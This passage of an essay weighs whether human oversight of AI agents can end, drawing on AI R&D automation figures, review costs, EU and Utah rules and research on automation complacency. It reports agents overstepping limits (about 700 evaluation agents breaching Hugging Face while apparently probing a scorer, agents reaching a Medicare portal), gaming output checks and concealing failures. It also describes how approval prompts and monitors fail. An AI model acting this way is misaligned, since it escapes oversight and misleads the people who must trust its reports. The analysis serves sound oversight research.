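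OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar division of labour. The company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities, judged results and decided whether to deploy systems.

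Both companies are measuring themselves with their own models. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built its index by collecting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorting them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Such methods may track changes over time reasonably well, but errors shared by the model doing the work and the model judging it would be hard to detect.

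Surveys of staff are not much better. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and found that the company's survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The most detailed outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives its main estimate, that scores for Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, largely through researchers using models as assistants, and sees some signs that fully autonomous contributions will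 soon matter more. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Outsiders cannot fully check this assessment either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment still supports the claim that people are doing less of the work, but it contains no example of a laboratory that has stopped needing them.

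### The cost of review

As agents get faster, human review becomes the slowest part of the process. Suppose a programmer takes eight hours to write a change and a colleague takes two hours to review it. If an agent writes the change ten times faster, the whole job takes 2.8 hours instead of ten, and review takes up 71% of that time. Even if the agent wrote instantly, the job would be only five times faster. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has encountered it with human code review.

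Human attention is scarce in other ways too. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes Anthropic's study of its own workforce, which found that agents spend around 80% of session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. An engineer quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

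McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts human oversight at 70–75% of the variable costs of an agent doing a customer-service task in banking. This excludes fixed costs such as infrastructure and maintenance. McKinsey gives neither a sample nor a method, and notes that tasks such as writing code use far more computing. The figure is often repeated more broadly, as a share of an agent's running costs, for example in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB.

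Human review can be affordable even when it makes up a high percentage of a job's total cost. If a job costs $1 in computing and $3 in human review, review is 75% of the total. If the computing cost then halves, review's share rises to 86%, although the reviewers do the same work for the same pay. In an illustrative example, McKinsey estimates that agents could reduce the cost of opening a customer's bank account from about $50–150 to $10–30, with two to four teams of people still providing oversight.

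The cost argument better supports the claim that companies should choose carefully what people review. Pan suggests basing the choice on the effect on customers, the money at risk, whether the action can be undone and how uncertain the case is. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has likewise argued that requiring approval for every action creates friction without necessarily improving safety.

Automated review can cover some of the work that people no longer check. Anthropic estimates that having Claude review every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed these bugs, so the review would have helped, but the other two-thirds would still have got through. When human review is expensive, a company has a reason to remove its reviewers even if the system is not ready to work without them.

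### Capable agents outside their limits

All this assumes that agents need less supervision as they get better at their work. In 2026, however, some highly capable agents went beyond what anyone had authorised. In June, AI agents gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

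In August, METR investigated the Hugging Face breach and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. People had the power to stop the agents but could not use it while they did not know what was happening.

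The breach shows that success rates are not enough to decide when human oversight can end. An agent can be very good at its task and still exceed its permissions, and greater skill lets it do more damage when it does. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This illustrates a known weakness of rewarding results, though it does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour. For example, a program that checks only the finished rota would also reward an agent that passed by changing the nurses' contracts.

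Those who think the need for oversight is temporary can reply that approving each step would have been impractical, because no one could have read 70,000 messages as they arrived. On this view, the remedy is stronger isolation, narrower permissions and automatic monitors that can block an action immediately. OpenAI partly took this approach when it shut down the service that ran its training environments, restored it with tighter restrictions and expanded its monitoring. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

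Research continued under these restrictions. On 7 August, after finding preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI confined it to more secure environments. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, but increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the fall. Strict controls on the most dangerous systems may therefore disrupt research less than a company fears, although much of the computing moves to models with fewer controls.

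This reply is convincing about step-by-step approval but less so about oversight as a whole. People at OpenAI decided to stop the training, chose the new limits and judged when work could resume. They tightened control because the model had become more capable. According to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that the company announced its research intern.

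Automatic monitors also need testing before they can replace people. Anthropic's count of blocked actions does not show how many harmful ones its monitor missed. Before the hospital let its agent change rotas without approval, it would need to know how good the agent's rotas were and how often the agent stayed within its permissions when nobody was watching.

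## The view that a person must answer for the decision

Suppose the hospital's agent is skilled and never exceeds its permissions. One night it moves a nurse from the resuscitation room to the fast lane for minor cases, and a man with a heart attack waits too long and dies. His family will want to know why the nurse was moved and will want the hospital to prevent another death. They may also want compensation. On this view, somebody must be able to give the reasons, bear the liability and fix what went wrong, and an AI system cannot do all of this however well it schedules staff.

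This argument applies even if mistakes are rare, because a family will still have questions after one fatal error in 100,000 shifts. It also applies when there is no mistake. Plan A lowered the average wait by making seriously ill patients wait an hour longer. Even if an agent carried it out flawlessly, those patients could ask who had decided this and by what right. The agent might write them a clearer explanation than a manager would, but it has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages, and nobody elected or appointed it to choose between patients. A better model does not change any of that, which makes this the most durable argument for oversight. It is less clear that the argument requires a person to approve every rota.

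### The responsibility gap

People have traditionally held a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this no longer works for learning machines, because their makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict how they will behave. A programmer who writes a bad rule has made an identifiable error, but someone who trains a neural network did not write the result and cannot fully foresee it. If people are responsible only for what they can control, she is not responsible for the network's behaviour, and neither is a hospital that uses it. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

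According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, he claims that the less people can directly control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

The weak step in the argument is inferring that nobody is responsible for what nobody could predict. A dog's owner cannot predict whom it will bite, but knows that dogs bite and can choose a lead, a muzzle or a different pet. Many legal systems make owners pay even if they took reasonable care. Legislators could close the gap in liability by treating the users of AI agents the same way. Blame is harder to assign, because perhaps nobody deserves it if the developer, the hospital and the charge nurse all acted sensibly.

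Philosophers have divided the responsibility gap into several parts. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision, no public body that can account for it to citizens, or nobody who feels obliged to prevent the next failure. A person in the loop might help by explaining the decision and feeling obliged to prevent another failure. The victim's family can get compensation without such a person if the law makes someone liable.

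### Meaningful human control

The best-known attempt to prevent the gap came from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners called for "meaningful human control", the principle that people, not computers, should remain in control of important decisions and morally responsible for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tried to specify what this requires.

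Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

Suppose the head of the emergency department wants shorter waits but never at the expense of resuscitation. If a motorway crash fills the resuscitation room and the agent keeps the resuscitation nurses in the fast lane, it fails the tracking condition, even if a charge nurse approved the rota an hour earlier. An agent that sends the nurses back at once could satisfy the condition without asking anyone. The tracing condition would also require someone, such as the head of the department, who understood what the agent could do and had accepted responsibility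 for using it.

This account therefore doesn't require a human in the loop. Greater capability can help with tracking, because a more capable agent may notice more of the facts that matter to people. But capability alone cannot satisfy the tracing condition, because people have to arrange who is responsible. The account is less helpful when the people behind a system disagree, because someone must then decide whose reasons the agent should track.

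### The moral crumple zone

An organisation can easily trace an outcome to a person if it can pick whoever was most directly involved. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents in highly automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, even if the operator had little control, and that this protects the technology but harms the operator.

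Software controls a modern airliner for most of a flight, but Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that US regulations hold the pilots legally responsible throughout and that courts have consistently upheld this. John Naughton, in *This morning’s Observer column*, applies Elish's idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, to Air France pilots and to the safety driver of an Uber test car.

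A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. She bore some of the blame, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had chosen a safety system that relied on one person staying alert for hours with almost nothing to do.

The charge nurse who has ten minutes to object to a rota while treating a cardiac arrest is in a worse position than that driver. An auditor who wanted to trace the decision to a person would accept her name in the record, but the family would learn very little from it about why the hospital had arranged things that way.

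### What European and American law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed legal statement of what an overseer should be able to do. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those that triage emergency patients. A system that assigns work to staff according to their behaviour or personal traits also counts, though a simple rota tool may not. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

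1. understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice and deal with faults;
2. stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

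The first three abilities concern what the overseer knows, and the other two what they can do. None of them requires a person to approve each output, so a system with a human on the loop can comply. The article is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

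Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This addresses part of Elish's concern, since a hospital could not comply by choosing a nurse who was forbidden to refuse. None of these duties applies yet. After a postponement in 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

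Article 22 of an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

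Europe's right to avoid automated decisions covers only those made "solely" by machine, so it would offer little protection if one click by a clerk made a decision human. Data protection authorities there have therefore advised that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough. California banned firing decisions made by AI alone in September 2026, and will have to settle whether a manager who signs whatever the software recommends has made the decision.

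### Responsibility in a bank

Financial regulators tend to place responsibility on the firm first. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's banks and insurers, proposed guidelines on AI risk management that cover AI agents. The guidelines would make a firm's board and senior managers responsible for overseeing the risks of its AI. The firm would keep an inventory of its AI systems and assess each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. It would match its controls, including human oversight, to the risk.

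A bank might let an agent draft replies to customers with only occasional checks, but require a person's approval before the agent moves a large sum. In both cases, the customer has an institution to complain to and the regulator has senior managers to question. This arrangement is practical in finance because a bank handles too many transactions for people to approve each one, and because it is easier to return money than to compensate an injured patient.

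### Prescription renewals in Utah

Responsibility in medicine usually falls on an individual. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* explains that the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any problems the patient has. Utah is testing an alternative under a 2024 law that lets the state temporarily waive rules for companies testing AI. In October 2025, it signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions.

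A patient proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against a national database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Most of the roughly 190 drugs on its list treat common conditions, but the list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding.

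The state published the signed terms as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). They reduce the doctors' role in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
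| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, after which the system works autonomously. The agreement sets the threshold by number of patients instead. It also has doctors keep reviewing renewals after the threshold, though too late to stop them from reaching the pharmacy. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and may refer any of them to a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that the second phase will begin only after the system has shown consistent safety in the first.

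Even if none of the 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, using the usual 95% confidence level. The later sampling could also miss dangerous renewals. If the system makes 10,000 renewals in a month and ten are dangerous, a random 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. Sampling over several months could reveal a faulty system, but most of the patients at risk would never have had a doctor consider their case.

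In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations, so the AI would have renewed about two of every 100 requests that neither doctor would have. The system referred the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers thought 31% of these referrals were too cautious.

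The 97% figure is generous because a second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had objected, so second opinions could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the company's system had collected, so they might miss a danger the system had failed to ask about. The sample was also small. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports a fairer comparison, in which reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. The state has also started an independent evaluation.

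About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded neither reports of serious safety incidents nor robust evidence of benefits. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news article from October, reports that a doctor still has to approve every renewal. The published results therefore come from a system with a human in the loop and cannot show what happens without one.

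Doctors' organisations object mainly to the later phases. In April, 11 of the licensing board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot, but the state refused. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that "physicians must remain responsible for clinical decisions". The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to defend physician oversight. The campaign group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The federal regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

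### Who answers for a bad renewal

Utah's agreement partly remedies the moral crumple zone. The state will not discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal is being the named prescriber. The agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the system, and injured patients keep their legal remedies against the company. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician.

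However, the protection covers only a named prescriber who does not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider. Under that wording, a doctor who telephoned a patient about a worrying answer might lose the protection. A rule meant to spare doctors from blame for decisions they didn't make could discourage them from taking part in those decisions.

Doctronic's liability is also uncertain. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, points out that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, she finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability if its errors injure patients. She told Stanford Law School that courts had not settled whether such a company has the same responsibility as a doctor, mostly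 because nobody had asked them to decide the question. This is a small, practical version of Matthias's gap. It exists because Utah moved the decision away from the doctor before anyone had established who would be liable instead.

Utah has since tried to clarify this by updating Doctronic's terms, and FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that a newer renewal pilot, run by August AI, has clearer liability provisions. That pilot is one of three the state announced on 5 October 2026. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that prescribers will again start by reviewing August AI's renewals in advance, then review them only afterwards in later phases. Another company, Nolla Health, will use AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne treatments, not just renewals. Mello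 had warned about this kind of expansion, in which approval for one limited use soon leads to a much larger role for AI.

### A person for each decision or for the system

Utah's plan separates approving a prescription from answering for it, which medicine has usually left to the same person. Once they are separate, accountability does not necessarily require a human in the loop. Explaining a harmful renewal requires good records and someone who can interpret them. Compensating the patient requires a company or insurer with enough money. Preventing the next injury requires someone with the power to change the system or switch it off. A named person in charge of the system could see to all of this without approving each renewal, and would notice patterns that a doctor handling single cases might miss.

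Defenders of individual approval can reply that, for some decisions, the person affected is entitled to have someone consider their circumstances first. An explanation afterwards is a poor substitute if the decision was to kill someone, withdraw treatment or dismiss an employee. The GDPR and California's law reflect this idea for some serious decisions. The idea applies less strongly to a routine prescription renewal that the patient has requested, especially when the patient can ask for a human doctor at any point, as in Utah. The accountability argument therefore supports requiring a human decision in a limited set of cases, chosen by how serious and reversible the consequences are.

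Even when a person must answer for the decision, a signature is not enough. If a doctor has one minute to approve each prescription renewal, sees only the system's summary, and gets complaints from her employer whenever she slows the queue, she carries the blame for decisions that the company has effectively made. Removing her would end that unfairness but leave the patient without a doctor who could refuse.

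The better remedy is to give her real authority. She needs time to read the case, access to the original records, freedom to refuse without penalty, and a way to have the system stopped if she keeps finding the same fault. Article 26 of the AI Act covers some of this but does not mention time. This is expensive, which is another reason to reserve individual approval for the decisions that need it.

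People should then be blamed for what they could control. At the hospital, the charge nurse would answer for a problem she could see and had time to correct, the department head for choosing Plan A, and the developer for a fault in the software. Even reviewers with the authority to refuse sometimes approve without checking.

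## The view that human checking often fails

Suppose the charge nurse has time to read every proposed rota and full authority to reject it. She finds nothing wrong with the first forty, but the forty-first leaves one nurse in the resuscitation room instead of two. People who hold this view would not be surprised if she approved it, however conscientious she is, because the job demands a kind of attention people are bad at sustaining. They think hospitals and software companies rely on reviewers to catch faults they mostly miss. The best-known critics want to rebuild oversight rather than abolish it.

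### The ironies of automation

The argument is older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers of industrial plants often automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not automate. This usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and both jobs get harder as the machine gets better.

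Operators need practice to take over from a machine, but automation takes that practice away. An operator who has watched a process for years may have become a beginner at controlling it, yet has to step in when something has gone wrong and the work needs more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Operators of manual plants, Bainbridge noted, might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, but someone answering an alarm does not have that time.

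Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, Bainbridge called the operator's task impossible, because the operator has no good basis for rejecting any of the computer's decisions.

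An emergency department charge nurse who used to write the rotas may remember that Friday evenings need a third nurse in triage, but a successor who has only approved rotas may never learn this. Bainbridge reported a similar worry about the automated plants of her day, whose supervisors relied on skills they had learned by running plants manually.

Automation can make the department safer even as the nurse's checking gets worse. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 changes a month, ten of them dangerous, and the nurse catches half, so five take effect. A better agent then proposes only one dangerous change a month, but because the nurse now rarely sees one, she has a one-in-twenty chance of catching it. On average, 0.95 dangerous changes take effect each month, about a fifth as many as before. The risk comes if the hospital still relies on her checking. It might let the agent handle drug orders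 too, on the grounds that a nurse approves everything.

### Approval prompts

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents recreate Bainbridge's problem and make it harder, because the person supervising an agent is often also using it to get their own work done. As the agent keeps asking permission to run commands, the user eventually stops paying close attention to what they are approving, which is called approval fatigue. Automation bias and anchoring can affect even the user's response to the first request. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view.

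Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This proves little by itself, because a careful user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. But Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

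Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have differed in other ways, such as clicking faster. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, however, because even fresh testers missed about five of every six dangerous commands.

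Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and someone guarding a real customer database might check more carefully. But Anthropic says that 62% of ordinary users have at some point bypassed the prompts or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

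### More work than reviewers can read

Even an alert reviewer has limited time. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. A reviewer would need about half an hour to read the messages behind an answer that named two cities.

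Companies face the same problem on a larger scale. Programmers traditionally review one another's changes before adding them to the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this practice at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The study covers 196,212 proposed changes from a panel of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Its total number of changes grew 3.1-fold but its number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

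| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers commented on a smaller percentage of changes than before, but on more changes in total. For every 100 changes the company used to produce, it now produced 310. Reviewers had commented on about 39 of the original 100 and now commented on about 65 of the 310. The number that nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

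Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged into the main program, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same code repository than a new feature. Much of the lost review may have been catching very little, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same faults. The damage may also take longer to appear, for example as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. The study cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and He and colleagues claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality.

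Reviewers did examine AI-written changes. After adjusting for size, these changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. It also cites research showing that many AI-generated changes get no review at all. These findings can both be true if people are careful with the changes they read but read a smaller share of them.

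Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes without signs of AI use, and the rate for changes with such signs was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors cause it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, and later fell below 30%. Their work was already getting less review than other people's in early 2024.

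People may also relax their checking in the wrong places. Projects usually have good reason to look harder at changes from people who don't maintain the code. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, among changes people made together with AI, those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

### A right answer by the wrong method

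Reading more of an agent's work helps only if the reader looks at the right part. Passi and Singh describe a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what a user asks for and what an agent does. The agent has to turn the goal into a plan and the plan into actions. It can go wrong at either step, and a plausible result may hide the error.

An agent made one such error in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. The researchers had filmed fruit flies while a small light turned on and off, and they asked the agent to compare the flies' speed in the two conditions. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but the agent used one fly's data to represent all of them.

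By chance, that fly was close to the group average. For example, if four flies sped up by 1, 2, 3 and 6 millimetres per second, the average would be 3, and measuring only the third fly would give the same answer. The agent's result fell within the range the laboratory had set, so it passed the check on its output. The researchers discovered the substitution only when they examined how the agent had produced the number.

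Passi and Singh set four conditions for effective oversight:

1. Knowledge: the person understands what the system can do and how it tends to fail.
2. Observation: they can see and interpret its steps as well as its output.
3. Control: they can limit its tools, data and permitted actions.
4. Intervention: they can stop or correct it before the damage spreads.

The fourth condition depends on the other three. In the laboratory, the researchers knew that the method required a separate average for each fly, and had records showing that the agent had skipped this step. Passi and Singh say that the developers of the agents they observed emphasise intervention, and sometimes control, but neglect knowledge and observation. Adding a pause button is easier than giving a usable account of what an agent has done. A user who cannot tell when to press the button may become a moral crumple zone.

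The case is good evidence that checking only the output can miss a serious error, but it does not show how often this happens. Human review also worked here, but these researchers were studying the agent and so had a reason to examine its methods. A laboratory that only wanted the result might have accepted the plausible number.

Passi and Singh go further and say that human oversight will always be necessary, because better agents will fail less often but never stop failing. Their premise is reasonable, but it does not show that a person must catch each failure. Even if people are needed to find new kinds of error, code can check for repeats of a known one. Once the researchers knew about this shortcut, they could have written a few lines of code to count how many flies each analysis used.

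### When a person improves on the machine

A reviewer who pays attention can still make a decision worse. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone.

Suppose an AI system correctly diagnoses 90 of 100 cases and a doctor working alone correctly diagnoses 80. When they work together, the doctor corrects four of the system's ten errors but replaces seven of its right answers with wrong ones. Together they get 87 right, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the system alone. The doctor would improve on the system only if she could tell which of its answers to distrust, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

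According to MIT Sloan, human-AI combinations were most likely to succeed at creating content and at tasks where people did better than the AI alone. As systems improve, people will do better on fewer decisions, so this result supports the case for removing reviewers. But Vaccaro and colleagues covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's agents existed. Their average is also weak evidence about cases where the reviewer knows something the system doesn't, such as that the X-ray room is closing early.

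### Careless approvals as training data

Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor review could also affect how the next version of an agent behaves. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. If they treat a tired user's approval as a sign of success, they reward the agent for whatever made the user approve.

For example, suppose the hospital's agent describes some dangerous rotas in plain detail and other, equally dangerous ones in a short, confident summary. The charge nurse approves 80% of the first group and 95% of the second. If each approval earns a reward of 1, training will favour the confident summaries, even though nobody intended this. The agent's next version would be harder to check, so the nurse would miss more faults and her approvals would be even less informative as training data.

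Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential feedback loop and have not shown it happening in a deployed agent, but each part is plausible. They cite evidence that people prefer and trust models that too readily agree with them, and that agents sometimes conceal failures by inventing files or results. Developers could weaken the loop by comparing approvals with an independent measure of quality before training on them. For instance, the hospital could have a second nurse check a sample of approved rotas without time pressure, and discard the approvals if she found too many faults.

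### Whether people adapt

One reply is that people will learn, as they learned not to trust every result from a search engine. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* offers some evidence for this. It describes a study in which experienced users in effect moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", as they let the agent work for longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often when something looked wrong.

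This may be a sensible use of attention, but frequent interruptions do not show that users interrupt at the right moments, and users cannot respond to failures they have not noticed. Mitchell and colleagues answer that judging a web page is much easier than following an agent's plan while it acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

People who hold this view have less convincing evidence for lasting harm to people's abilities than for inattention. They cite early measurements of reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. Those writers may have been thinking less about their essays, but the measurements do not show that they became worse at catching a machine's mistakes. Bainbridge's claim that unused skills fade is more relevant, although an office worker's skills may not fade at the same rate as those of someone controlling a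 chemical process.

Another reply is that better tools will help. In the fly laboratory, a researcher checked one analysis with a simple graph of the positions of a fly's two front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines did not rise and fall in opposition, he could see at a glance that something had gone wrong earlier, without reading the agent's log. However, the graph could miss other errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks right.

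Developers increasingly use AI to help review code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review, and 89% checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. The second figure is encouraging if developers reported their habits accurately. But the study found no evidence that AI review removes the problem of having too many changes to review. Its interviews suggest that developers may adopt the tools because the volume of changes is growing.

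### Designing review that works

Mitchell and colleagues collect many remedies from research on attention, automation and interface design. They recommend combining these remedies but did not test them on people who supervise agents. Four of the remedies apply directly to the charge nurse's job.

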